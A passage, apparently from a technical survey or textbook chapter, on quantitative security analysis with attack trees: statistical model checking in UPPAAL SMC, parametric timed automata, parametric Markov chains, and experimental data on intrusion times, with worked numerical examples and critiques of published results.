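It is less clear whether anyone still maintains CORA. *From Timed Automata to Stochastic Hybrid Games* (Larsen, 2017) listed it as the UPPAAL family's optimisation branch, but later attack tree studies used other programs. ATTop can prepare models for CORA, but its published example used ADTool for cost and UPPAAL for time. Arias and colleagues used UPPAAL and another model checker, IMITATOR, which can also handle unknown durations. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. An analyst whose tree has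 no shared steps can do without CORA by combining pairs of costs and times from the bottom of the tree up.

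## Simulating attackers and defenders with UPPAAL SMC

In the home device tree, every step worked at the first attempt and took a known time. Real attackers fail and try again, and nobody knows beforehand how long a bribe or a break-in will take. With these uncertainties in the model, an analyst can use UPPAAL SMC, another tool in the UPPAAL family, to estimate how often the attack succeeds by a deadline and what it costs on average. The tool uses statistical model checking, simulating the attack many times and calculating both estimates from the results.

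### A race between components

UPPAAL SMC works on stochastic timed automata, in which probabilities replace the open choices of a timed automaton. *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a run as a series of races. Each component, such as the attacker or an alarm, draws a random delay. The one with the shortest delay moves first, the others react, and all draw again. If a component has an earliest and a latest time for its move, every moment in between is equally likely. If it has no latest time, the delay follows an exponential distribution.

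Drawing the delay again partway through does not distort either of these two distributions. The exponential is memoryless, so the time remaining has the same distribution however long the delay has already run. A uniform delay of 20 to 28 hours that is still running after 24 hours is equally likely to end at any moment in the remaining four, which is what the new draw assumes.

Suppose a thief needs 20 to 28 hours to copy a file, and the defenders need 24 to 40 hours from the same starting point to cut the connection. In one run, the thief draws 25 hours and the defenders draw 31, so the thief finishes first. In the next, the thief draws 27 and the defenders draw 26, so the defenders win. With only two components, we can calculate with a short integral that the defenders win exactly 6.25% of the time. Such a short calculation is rarely available for a dozen components that react to one another.

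Costs accumulate in clocks that advance at different rates. Unlike the prices in a priced timed automaton, these costs can affect how a run proceeds, so an attacker may switch to cheaper methods as the money runs out.

This makes an exhaustive search impractical. It would have to follow every combination of completed steps, elapsed time and money spent, and attach a probability to each, whereas a simulation follows one path at a time. Ter Beek, Legay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* that the runs are also independent, so an analyst can spread them over many processors.

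A simulator needs a probability for every choice, including the attacker's, so a cleverer attacker may do better than the simulated one.

### How many runs are enough

Let *p* be the true probability of success and p̂ the share of *N* simulated attacks that succeed. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

If the analyst accepts a chance δ of a larger error, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *N* gives

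N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and *N* is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. An error of 0.05 needs only 738 runs, because *N* is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only 44% more runs.

The formula doesn't include the size of the model, so a tree with a thousand leaves needs as many runs as one with ten, although each run takes longer. The bound is conservative because it holds for any value of *p*. Methods that use the spread of the results need about 9,600 runs when *p* is near 0.5, and fewer when it is near 0 or 1.

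### Attacks too rare to simulate

An absolute error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an attack that succeeds once in a million attempts. In 98% of experiments with 18,400 runs, the attack would never succeed, and the analyst would report a probability of 0 ± 0.01. A company with a million such devices in customers' homes needs a more precise estimate, but getting within 10% of the true probability at 95% confidence would take about 384 million runs.

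Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the attack has six steps, each with a single attempt and a 10% chance of success. With importance sampling, the analyst raises each chance to 50%, so one run in 64 succeeds on average, and then counts each success as (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a success. The estimate still averages one in a million, but about 24,000 runs give the same precision.

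Importance splitting does not change the model's probabilities. The program simulates the first stage many times, starts new runs from the points where that stage succeeded, and repeats this for each later stage. If a tenth of the runs get through each of the six stages, multiplying the fractions gives an estimated success probability of one in a million for the whole attack. This takes about 125,000 short runs.

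Importance sampling can go wrong without warning. If the attack has a second route and the analyst doesn't raise the chances along it, the simulation will hardly ever take that route and the estimate will usually be too low. Neither method helps with bad inputs, which matter a lot for rare attacks. If each of the six steps works 20% of the time instead of 10%, the attack is 64 times as likely.

### Swapping a tag in a shop

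Jensen and colleagues' example is an attacker who wants to replace a radio identification tag on goods in a shop. They built on a 2016 model by Gadyatskaya and colleagues, which had a fixed cost per attempt, and made the cost grow with time. These are the attacker's actions:

| Action | Chance of success per attempt | Cost per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an employee to bribe | 80% | 4 |
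| Bribe the employee | 70% | 5 |
| Threaten | 70% | 5 |
| Blackmail | 70% | 5 |
| Send a false tag | 50% | 2.5 |
| Infiltrate the management | 50% | 3.5 |
| Order a replacement tag | 60% | 0 |
| Break the tag authentication | 60% | 4.25 |

Threats or blackmail alone are enough, and no defence in the tree stops them. Bribery fails only if the shop has both trained its staff to resist and threatened to fire anyone who gives in. Training staff to spot tricks blocks the false tag and the infiltration. Authenticating tags blocks only the replacement order, and only until the attacker breaks the authentication.

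The attack tree is a yes-or-no formula that becomes true once the right actions have succeeded, and it serves as the attacker's goal. The attacker's behaviour is in a separate profile, which determines what the attacker tries next. A timed attacker has a range of possible durations for each action, which is enough to find out whether an attack can meet a deadline. A stochastic attacker also has a probability for each choice and a probability distribution for each action's duration. A third component, the environment, determines whether an attempt succeeds, and the attacker may try again after a failure.

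This separation lets an analyst test a careful thief and a reckless one on the same tree. Jensen and colleagues' basic profile favours actions that preserve the budget. An action's weight is the share of the initial budget that would be left if the action cost its maximum. With a budget of 500 and nothing spent, an action that costs up to 50 has a weight of 0.9, and one that costs up to 100 has a weight of 0.8. After the attacker has spent 380, the weights are 0.14 and 0.04, so the cheaper action is three and a half times as likely as the other. An attacker who can't afford any action gives up.

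With the shop choosing its defences at random before the attack, UPPAAL SMC produced these estimates:

| Time limit | Probability of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 35 |
| 50 | 52% | 143 |
| 100 | 84% | 222 |
| 200 | 95% | 193 |
| 400 | 95% | 233 |

The probability stops rising at 95%, presumably because the remaining attackers run out of money. The costs contain an error. The average falls from 222 to 193 with a longer time limit, but a longer limit can't make any run cheaper, because spending stops when the attack succeeds or time runs out. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Each average came from 500 runs, and the margin of error of 35 in a separate test with 30 runs suggests a margin of about 9 for 500.

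### Comparing attackers

Jensen and colleagues then gave each action an extra weight to represent an attacker's preferences. With a time limit of 1,000, the average cost was 229 ± 35 for an attacker whose weights were all 1 and 208 ± 33 for one whose weights were all 1,500. Only the ratios between weights matter, so these two attackers are equivalent and the difference of 21 is sampling error. An attacker with a strong preference for threats had an average cost of 120 ± 20, which is too much lower to be explained by sampling error.

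To find the cheapest profile, they let each of the eight weights be 1 or 150, which gives 256 attackers, and simulated each one ten times per round. Analysis of variance compares the spread between the attackers' average costs with the spread among each attacker's own runs. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, Tukey's test identifies the pairs that differ, and the procedure drops the more expensive of each pair. (The printed algorithm mistakenly drops the cheaper one.)

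The test identified 64 of the 256 attackers as more expensive and detected no cost differences among the other 192. Those 192 may still differ in cost, but by too little to detect with the runs available. Repeating the test after every round also raises the risk of detecting a difference that doesn't exist.

In their talk slides, Jensen and colleagues presented analysis of variance as a way to check how well defences work against a family of attackers. The published experiment instead ranked attackers, while the shop's defences varied at random.

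### Which defences are worth having

*Mitigating Security Risks through Attack Strategies Exploration* (Mediouni, Nouri and colleagues, 2018) ranked the defences in the same tree. Each attempt had a fixed cost: 50 for a false tag, 80 for identifying an employee, 100 for a bribe, and 700 for threats or blackmail. A genetic algorithm evolved attack strategies, tested each by simulation and kept those that succeeded at low cost.

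The tree is small enough to check by hand. An action with price *c* and success probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*. On average, a false tag costs 50/0.5 = 100, bribery costs 80/0.8 + 100/0.7 ≈ 243, and threats cost 700/0.7 = 1,000. Gadyatskaya and colleagues got their estimates from UPPAAL Stratego, which learns strategies by trial and error.

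| Defences in place | Cheapest route left | By hand | Genetic algorithm | UPPAAL Stratego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | False tag | 100 | 96 | 111 |
| Training against tricks | Bribery | 243 | 238 | 299 |
| Training against tricks, threat of firing, tag authentication | Bribery | 243 | 238 | 411 |
| Both kinds of training, threat of firing | Threats or blackmail | 1,000 | 967 | 1,001 |
| All four | Threats or blackmail | 1,000 | 968 | 1,038 |

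The genetic algorithm's figures are slightly below the true minimum, probably because it picks the lowest of many noisy estimates and so favours strategies whose costs were underestimated by chance. The errors from UPPAAL Stratego are more serious for a defender. If a shop already trains staff against tricks, adding tag authentication and the threat of firing leaves the cheapest attack unchanged, but Stratego's figures imply that these additions raise the attacker's cost by 112.

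Mediouni and colleagues started with all the defences and removed any whose loss would lower the attacker's cost by less than 5%, which eliminated only tag authentication. Of the remaining three, removing the training against tricks would cut the attacker's cost by 90%, and removing either of the other two would cut it by 75%. Testing each defence alone would give different results, because training against bribery and the threat of firing each achieve nothing on their own.

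The ranking also depends on how much threats cost. In Jensen and colleagues' version, threats cost no more per unit of time than bribes. If both take equally long, threats are cheaper, and spending money to prevent bribery makes little sense.

### Defenders who act during the attack

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the defender chooses defences once, before the attack begins. They considered this more realistic than a defender who actively fights the attacker. The model suits a shop deciding on staff training, but it leaves out detection and response.

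*The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (2016), by Hermanns, Krämer and colleagues, treats the attack as a game in which both sides act while the outcome is undecided. Attackers can gain skill and knowledge from earlier steps. Arcile and André explain that the diagrams can contain cycles and events that happen on their own schedule, and that each node becomes a stochastic timed automaton. A reset gate makes an earlier event undecided again, so it can represent a stolen password that expires before the thief obtains the token.

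Jensen and colleagues objected that this sacrifices the simplicity of attack–defence trees, because users have to think about things like reset gates. In their approach, a security specialist draws a familiar tree and a script translates it into automata. But their simpler model lets the attacker bribe an employee before identifying one. They planned to put the actions in order and let defenders respond during the attack, which would bring back some of the complexity they had criticised. A model without detection and response is too simple for studying response time.

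### Accidents and attacks together

A drone may crash because a part breaks or because somebody interferes with it. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017), by Kumar and Stoelinga, combines attack trees with fault trees, which engineers use for accidents. An analyst can then look for the most likely cause, accidental or deliberate, of a failure within a given time or budget. Kumar and Stoelinga translated these trees into stochastic timed automata and applied them to three cases, including an oil pipeline.

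*Bridging safety and security in complex systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of a drone that hits a person if it has a damaged rotor (70%), miscalculates its path (20%) or loses messages (50%). If these are independent, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 88%. An attacker can also cause message loss by flooding the network. If this works 40% of the time, the probability of message loss rises to 70% and that of a collision rises five points to 93%. If better maintenance had already cut the rotor risk to 7%, the same attack would add 15 points, from 63% to 78%. The value of a security fix therefore depends on how safe the drone is otherwise.

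Arcile and André describe a related study of a virtual-reality classroom for autistic young people. In the study's UPPAAL SMC model, a denial-of-service attack combined with unauthorised access always led to a loss of information. Simulation alone can't establish "always", because even if 738 runs in a row end that way, the attack could still fail about 0.4% of the time.

For the drone, Pekaric and colleagues use a program that lists the software on board, looks up its known vulnerabilities, builds the attack trees automatically and passes the combined tree to a checker for fault trees. They chose this method over stochastic timed automata because they found the translation easier and the checking much faster, and because they wanted to see how the risk changed over time, not its absolute value. They left out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand and an inaccurate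 profile could create a false sense of security.

Pekaric and colleagues take their attack rates from a public score that estimates how likely anybody is to exploit a vulnerability, which is different from the chance that someone will exploit it on this drone. They also describe the score as covering 12 months, but their formula spreads it over 30 days. If 12 months is right, the rates are about 12 times too high.

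They presented the program to experts at a workshop with two surveys and report that the feedback supported its relevance and usability. This is useful evidence about whether engineers would adopt such a tool, but not about whether the calculated risks are right.

### Richer profiles and uncertain inputs

RisQFLan, a tool by ter Beek and colleagues, lets analysts write an attacker's behaviour as a small program. Defences can be partly effective, and a countermeasure can start when the defenders detect an attempt. In one example, robbers can open a bank vault or blow it up, and an explosion triggers a lockdown. The model has infinitely many states, so an exact check is impossible. RisQFLan instead ran 400 simulations in 16 seconds and estimated that the robbery succeeds 17% of the time.

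Those 400 runs produced 800 estimates, one for each of eight events at each of 100 steps. Each estimate has 90% confidence, so about 80 of them could be off by more than the stated margin. An analyst who picks the most striking estimate should check it with new simulation runs.

A case study on bypassing the login of a wireless network shows how much the attacker's profile matters. An attacker who knew the right order of steps always succeeded. One who chose steps at random succeeded just over 60% of the time, and one who favoured the wrong order succeeded about 40% of the time. A random attacker who could undo mistakes always succeeded but took longer. Results from an exact model checker matched the simulations for the first three attackers, but the model of the fourth was too large to check.

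Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024) point out in *QuADTool* that RisQFLan counts steps rather than hours, so it can't directly calculate how long defenders have to respond. Their program, QuADTool, supports reset gates and exports trees with times to UPPAAL and the model checker Modest. Of the 42 published models they collected, 17 contained gates that the older ADTool format couldn't represent, so researchers, at least, use more than plain trees. However, the timed analysis in Modest crashed on models with as few as five nodes.

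QuADTool's main addition is to accept a margin and a confidence level for each input, which it propagates up the tree. These are useful because the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound covers only the error from simulating too few runs. Even a million runs will give a precise but incorrect result if a success probability is wrong.

In the example, an attacker wants access to a digital power meter. The attacker has to get the credentials in one of three ways and enter them, and half the meters have extra authentication that stops the attack. With exact inputs, the probability of success is 46%. Dorfhuber and colleagues then estimated each of the five inputs from 1,000 simulated trials, with margins of up to three percentage points. From these estimates, QuADTool calculated a 46% probability of success with a margin of 13 points. The confidence fell from 95% for each input to 77% for the result, because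 all five inputs have to be within their margins at once.

That range, from 33% to 59%, is much wider than it needs to be. A higher chance for any attack step never hurts the attacker, and a higher chance of extra authentication never helps, so the lowest and highest results come from setting every input to its worst or best value for the attacker. Those settings give 41.8% and 49.5%. QuADTool's range is wider because its rule for OR gates adds the margins for all three ways to get the credentials in full, although failing at one matters little when another works.

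## When the rates and costs are unknown

QuADTool needs an estimate and a margin for every input, but often nobody has either. For example, the cost of finding a network port in a stranger's house depends on the house. An analyst can still vary the unknown input and see how the result changes, solve for every value that would let an attack succeed, or give the input a probability distribution.

The Stuxnet sensitivity table was made by varying one input at a time, which can miss the combined effect of two wrong guesses. Suppose a server requires both a password and a token. Each takes four days to steal, the attacker works on both at the same time, and copying the file takes one more day, so the attack takes five days. Halving the duration of one theft changes nothing, because the attacker still has to wait for the other, and an analyst who tested the two separately would conclude that neither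 matters. But halving both cuts the attack to three days.

Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but ten values for each of six inputs require a million runs. The runs may also skip the value at which the answer changes. In the lecture slides *Formal verification*, André (2024) gives the example of a delay that is meant to be 8 but turns out to be 7.99.

### Leaving the numbers as letters

In *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019), André, Lime and colleagues replaced some of a tree's durations and costs with parameters and used a program to find every combination of values that permits an attack. Their trees can include accidents as well as attacks.

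They turned each leaf and gate into a parametric weighted timed automaton. Its guards and invariants can compare a clock with a known number or with a timing parameter, which is an unknown constant. It also has weights, variables that hold amounts such as costs, and an edge can increase a weight by an unknown amount. For a step with duration *p* and cost *q*, the active location has the invariant x ≤ p, and the edge out of it has the guard x ≥ p and the update w := w + q.

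An automaton can have several weights, so a single run can track both the attacker's spending and the victim's losses. But only moves have a cost, so the model can't include costs that build up over time, such as an hourly wage. Weights can't appear in guards either, so the model can't stop an attack when the attacker runs out of money.

ATTop translates the tree into automata, which the model checker IMITATOR searches using a procedure called reachability synthesis. Each search state consists of the automata's current locations and a set of linear inequalities over the clocks and parameters. When the top gate succeeds, IMITATOR eliminates the clocks from the inequalities, which leaves a condition on the parameters alone. It collects these conditions until no states are left to explore.

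The server makes a small example. Stealing the password takes two days and costs $500, copying the file takes one day and costs $100, and stealing the token takes *p* days and costs *q* dollars. The search splits according to which theft finishes first:

| First theft to finish | Condition | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | p ≤ 2 | 3 days | $600 + q |
| Password | p ≥ 2 | p + 1 days | $600 + q |

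An attacker with five days and $900 can therefore succeed if and only if *p* is at most 4 and *q* is at most 300. Even without knowing the true values of *p* and *q*, the company only needs to determine whether it can raise one of them above its limit, for example by making the token take more than four days to steal.

### Why the search ends on a tree

For parametric timed automata in general, no program can always determine whether some parameter values let the automaton reach a given location. André, Lime and Ramparison (2019), in *Parametric updates in parametric timed automata*, describe this problem as well known to be undecidable. The difficulty comes from loops, which let an automaton use its clocks and a parameter to store numbers and count. With enough clocks, it can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether it reaches a location would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary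 program ever stops, which is impossible.

Because a tree has no loops, each leaf and gate starts at most once and then either succeeds or fails. These events can happen in only finitely many orders, and each order gives a finite set of inequalities. The search therefore always ends, and its answer is exact.

The analysis may still take a very long time, because 20 steps running in parallel can finish in more than two billion billion orders. Arcile and André describe a technique by Petrucci and colleagues that uses the layers of a tree to skip many of these orders.

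The search is no longer guaranteed to finish if the model contains a loop, such as a stolen password that expires and has to be stolen again, or a failed step that the attacker can retry without limit. It can still be useful, though. Arcile and André report that Li and colleagues' method for checking security protocols with unknown timings may never finish, yet it found a previously unknown timing attack on Kerberos V, a protocol for logging in to networks.

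### The home device with two unknowns

André and colleagues applied their method to the tree for the home device. They left open the cost of finding a network port, here called *c*, and the maximum number of hours needed to break the wireless keys, here called *b*. The costs in their tree differ from those in the version that Kumar and colleagues published:

| Basic attack steps | Kumar and colleagues | André and colleagues |
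|---|---|---|
| Find the wireless network | $10 | $10 |
| Break the WPA keys | $100 | $80 |
| Spoof a MAC address | $50 | $38 |
| Credentials, exploit and script together | $210 | $142 |

The $38 and $142 are not in their text, but they follow from the totals that IMITATOR reported. Two of its conditions are:

Wired: total time = 11.5, total cost = c + 180, b ≥ 11.5

Wireless: 11.5 ≤ total time ≤ b + 1.5, total cost = 232

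The wired attack takes 11.5 hours and costs $180 plus the cost of finding a port. The wireless attack costs $232 and takes 11.5 hours, or longer if the keys are hard to break.

The condition for the wired attack depends on *b* because the OR gate starts both routes, and this condition covers the runs in which the attacker is still trying to break the keys when the script finishes. Runs in which that attempt ended earlier presumably fall under other conditions that IMITATOR found. The total leaves out the money spent on the abandoned wireless route, because a step passes its cost up the tree only if it succeeds. The totals are therefore right for an attacker who picks one route but too low for one who pays for both.

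Under André and colleagues' own conditions, the wired route is cheaper than the wireless route only if finding a port costs less than $52. This doesn't support their conclusion that a smart attacker could choose the wired route regardless of time and resources. With the costs in Kumar and colleagues' version, the threshold is $60. The main benefit of leaving *c* open is finding such a threshold, which an analyst who tried only $10 would miss.

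The other parameter, the maximum time for breaking the keys, is less useful to defenders than it seems. The search checks whether an attack can succeed, so it lets the attacker break the keys in any time the model allows. Raising the maximum from 20 hours to 200 leaves the fastest attack at 11.5 hours. To find out whether a stronger wireless password would help, a homeowner would need to treat the minimum as the unknown instead. But the fastest wireless attack slows down only once that minimum exceeds the ten hours the attacker needs to get the credentials.

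The calculations took one to nine seconds with four parameters, on a computer with 2 GB of memory. In the device example, two of the four were the total time and total cost, so only two inputs were unknown. Two unknowns are enough to find a threshold between two routes, but a tree like Stuxnet's has far more, because nearly every duration in it is a guess.

### Was the rocket sabotaged?

The other case in *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* is the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket during preparations for a test in September 2016. The rocket stored helium in vessels wrapped in carbon fibre. In the tree, the explosion begins when oxygen becomes trapped at one of these vessels and friction ignites it. The oxygen can get there in several ways:

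| Cause | Time units | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel has buckled, and liquid oxygen pools under the wrapping | 3 | $0 |
| Very cold helium causes solid oxygen to form | 1 to 3 | $0 |
| An attacker introduces liquid oxygen into a buckled vessel | 8 to 13 | $1,700 |
| An attacker places solid oxygen near the vessel | 6 | Unknown |

André and colleagues concluded that the explosion was more likely to be an accident, because both kinds of sabotage would be very expensive. But $1,700 is not much money for somebody who wants to destroy a rocket, and the cost of placing solid oxygen was a parameter they had left open. IMITATOR's condition allows that cost to be anything from zero upward. They assumed it was high because they thought SpaceX had surely secured its launch site.

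Even a correct cost would not show whether such an explosion was an accident or sabotage. An accident costs an attacker nothing by definition, so comparing costs always favours that explanation. The relative likelihood of the two causes depends on how often each occurs. If one test in 1,000 ended in such an explosion by accident and one in 100,000 by sabotage, an explosion would be 100 times as likely to be an accident as sabotage. Cost affects that ratio only by deterring some saboteurs. The tree contains no probabilities, which André and colleagues hoped to add later.

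André, Lime and colleagues (2021) added countermeasures in the journal version. Arias and colleagues also made the defenders' speed a parameter, so a model checker can compute the longest a defence can take and still block an attack. This limit is more useful to a security team than the attacker's costs, because the team can measure its own speed.

Later work also applied timed automata to detection. Wazuh is an open-source platform that searches system logs for signs of intrusion, and its rules can overlap or cancel each other out. *Modeling Wazuh rules with Weighted Timed Automata* (2024) proposes translating the rules into automata and using UPPAAL to check that each one can still trigger. Another project, still in progress in 2024, used parametric timed automata to model connected devices that share their operating data.

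### A formula for the risk

In their 2022 survey, Arcile and André found no translation of attack trees into timed automata that combined probabilities with unknown parameters. Parametric Markov chains do allow unknown parameters in their probabilities or rates, and the model checkers PRISM and Storm can calculate a result as a formula in those parameters.

The server again shows how. The attacker steals the password at a rate of 0.5 per day and the token at 0.25, and then copies the file at an unknown rate *c*. Meanwhile, the defenders detect and stop the attack at an unknown rate *d*. As in the privilege graph, each event's chance of happening first is its share of the total rate. The attacker can get the password and then the token before the defenders respond with probability

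0.5/(0.75 + d) × 0.25/(0.25 + d),

or the token and then the password with probability

0.25/(0.75 + d) × 0.5/(0.5 + d).

Adding these and multiplying by the probability of copying the file in time gives

P = 0.125(0.75 + 2d) / [(0.25 + d)(0.5 + d)(0.75 + d)] × c/(c + d).

This is a rational function, one polynomial divided by another. If copying takes one day on average and responding takes five, then *c* is 1, *d* is 0.2 and the formula gives the same 40% risk as the earlier calculation for this server. The formula can also be solved for *d*. To keep the risk below 10% with the same copying rate, *d* has to be at least 0.68, so the defenders' average response time can be at most about 35 hours.

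The formula's derivatives show which rate affects the risk most. At these values, the derivative is −1.52 with respect to *d* and 0.067 with respect to *c*. Raising the response rate by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.22, should therefore lower the risk by about 3 percentage points, while reducing the copying rate by 10% should lower it by only 0.7 points. Recalculating with the full formula gives 2.9 and 0.7 points. The full formula is better for larger changes because the derivatives change as the rates do.

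Formulas like this can become enormous in a model with many states and parameters. They also cover only questions without a fixed deadline, such as who finishes first or how long an attack takes on average. The probability of copying the file within five days, for example, contains terms like e^(−5c), so it isn't a rational function.

### Checking a whole range

An analyst can often give a range for an unknown rate. A region is a set of such ranges, one for each parameter. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) describes the problem of checking whether a requirement holds for all of the infinitely many Markov chains in a region.

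Suppose copying the file takes an average of 20 to 30 hours, and the defenders take an average of 4 to 6.7 days to respond. As with the inputs for the power meter, the highest and lowest risks come from setting every rate to its best or worst value for the attacker, so they are at corners of the region. The risk is 32% with the slowest copying and fastest response, and just under 50% with the fastest copying and slowest response. The defenders don't yet know the exact risk, but they know it is below 50%.

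A timed tree without defenders likewise needs only two runs, one with every step at its slowest and one with every step at its fastest.

Raising some parameters helps the attacker at one step and hurts at another. Suppose a share *p* of a company's many laptops run an old operating system, and an attack succeeds only if one randomly chosen laptop runs it and a second doesn't. The probability of success is then p(1 − p). If *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, both ends of that range give 24%, but the true maximum is 25%, at *p* = 0.5.

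Parameter lifting avoids missing such a maximum by letting each state use whichever extreme value is worst. For the laptops, it uses 0.6 in the first step and 0.4 in the second, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 36%. No single value of *p* could produce this, but the true risk can't be higher. If the company only needs to know that the risk is at most 40%, the check is finished. If the limit is 30%, the program splits the range in half and repeats the calculation on each half. Both give at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, which meets the limit. Splitting the range further brings the bound closer to 25%.

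*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends this method to deadlines. Markov automata have both exponentially distributed delays and nondeterministic choices, so they can represent an attacker who chooses between routes. The extended method divides time into small steps and then applies parameter lifting. Lifting can make the bound too loose, but the error shrinks as the parameter ranges narrow.

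### A distribution over the rates

A range doesn't indicate which of its values are likely, and it can be too wide to help a security team plan much. For example, if an attack has a constant rate between 0.05 and 0.35 per day, the chance that it is still unfinished after 30 days is between 0.003% and 22%.

*Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a probability distribution, called a prior, on the rates. The prior might come from asking several experts or from updating earlier estimates with data. The paper's program draws a set of rates from the prior, calculates the resulting probability curve, and repeats this about 100 times. It then fits a band around the curves and calculates how likely the band is to contain the curve from a new draw. In an example about the end of an epidemic, 100 curves established with 99% confidence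 that a wide band would contain the next curve at least 79.4% of the time. For a much narrower band, the guaranteed minimum was only 7.5%.

The method works with tens of parameters, and the program needs only samples from the prior, not its formula. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) applies a similar approach to models with open choices. In both cases, the guarantee covers only new draws from the same prior, so it offers no protection if all the experts underestimated the attacker.

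A band shows how much the risk depends on the unknown rates. To get a single probability for the next attack, an analyst can average the curves. With one unknown rate and a convenient prior, this takes only a short integral. Suppose λ, the rate at which an attack succeeds, has a gamma distribution with shape 2 and the density

f(λ) = b²λe^(−bλ), where b = 10 days.

The mean rate is 2/b, or 0.2 per day. If the rate were known, the chance that the attack was still unfinished after *t* days would be e^(−λt). Averaging this over all possible rates gives

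S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) b²λe^(−bλ) dλ = b²/(b + t)² = (10/(10 + t))².

Here is how that compares with two shortcuts that replace the distribution with a single rate:

| Days | Unfinished, averaged over all rates | Unfinished, using the mean rate (0.2) | Unfinished, using the mean duration (10 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 36.8% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 13.5% | 36.8% |
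| 30 | 6.3% | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 2.0% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |

Using the mean rate makes an attack lasting more than 30 days look 25 times rarer than it is. A simpler case shows why. Suppose half of all attackers have a rate of 0.35 per day and the other half have a rate of 0.05, so the mean is again 0.2. After 30 days, almost none of the fast attackers are still at work, but 22% of the slow ones are, or 11% of all attackers. Nearly every long attack therefore comes from a slow attacker, but a calculation with the mean rate treats all attackers as medium-speed.

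A company that deletes its logs after 30 days might rely on the 0.25% figure and expect to lose the beginning of one attack in 400, when the correct number is one in 16.

Using the mean duration causes a different problem. The average attack takes 10 days, not the 5 days that a rate of 0.2 would suggest, because slow attacks raise the average so much. An expert who remembers past attacks is likely to give the 10-day figure. The corresponding rate of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance of success within one day, when the true chance is 17.4%. For defenders who hope to respond within a day, this error is more dangerous than the other one because it understates the chance of a fast attack.

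Uncertainty about the rate also means that the time to success is no longer memoryless, as it is for an exponential with a known rate. An attack that has just begun has a 17% chance of succeeding within a day. After 30 days without success, the chance of succeeding the next day is 5%, because the attack's rate is probably low. The hazard rate is 2/(10 + t), so it falls from 0.2 per day at the start to 0.05 after 30 days.

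If every attack has the same unknown rate, data from past attacks can narrow the distribution of that rate. After *n* attacks that lasted *T* days in total, the shape becomes 2 + *n* and *b* becomes 10 + *T*. If 40 recorded attacks took 200 days in total, the mean rate is still 0.2 per day, but the chance that a new attack lasts more than 30 days falls from 6.3% to 0.37%. Treating the rate as exactly 0.2 gives a slightly lower chance of 0.25%.

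If attackers differ, more records will help the analyst estimate those differences but won't remove them, so the 6.3% may be right however many attacks the analyst has seen. For a company that faces two attacks at once, the chance that both are still unfinished after 30 days is 2.0% if the attackers share one unknown rate, but 0.4% if each has a separate rate. Measured intrusion times can help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

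## What measured intrusion times look like

Recorded intrusion times would follow an exponential distribution if every attacker worked at the same constant rate. Differences among attackers or their targets should produce more very short and very long times than an exponential distribution would. The evidence comes from an experiment with students, detections on a large number of ordinary computers, and security companies' case files. Each source measures time differently, so an analyst can't use the figures directly as times for the leaves of an attack tree.

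### Students against a university network

Littlewood and colleagues had proposed experiments with "tame" attackers to find out how much effort a breach takes. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe the pilot in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. As far as they knew, it was the first experiment of its kind. The target was a network at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where 22 Sun workstations shared one file server and stayed in normal use throughout.

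The researchers planned to use 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Each had an ordinary account and physical access to the workstations but not the file server. The system administrator worked as usual, acting mainly when something broke or a user complained. The researchers planted no weaknesses, because planting them might have made the data unrealistic, and they accepted a substantial risk that nobody would break in.

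The experimenters wanted to measure effort instead of elapsed time. They had no obvious way to combine expertise and hours into one measure, so they chose students of similar ability. The students reported their own activities, so the data could only be as accurate as their reports. Some kinds of attack were also forbidden because they could have harmed the network's other users.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any that occur to luck. Breaches are much more frequent in the standard attack phase, then become rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to come up with something new.

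The exponential distribution fitted the times between breaches in the standard phase. The hazard rate over a whole attack is therefore low, then high, then low again. This pattern combines the two tendencies that Littlewood and colleagues had expected, which are that attackers learn and that they run out of easy ideas.

An analyst who ignores the learning phase can badly overestimate a beginner's chance of an early breach. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), which used the experiments as a source, reports that a two-person team needed about four hours per breach on average. An exponential distribution with that mean gives an 86% chance of a breach within eight hours. But if a new team first needs ten hours of learning, its chance within eight hours is close to zero. A tree can represent this with a sequential AND gate that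 puts a learning step before the attack.

Using students also made an exponential fit more likely, because people with similar skills working on the same network come about as close to sharing a single rate as an experiment allows. The good fit supports using an exponential for one kind of attacker on one kind of task, but it doesn't show that attackers in general have the same rate.

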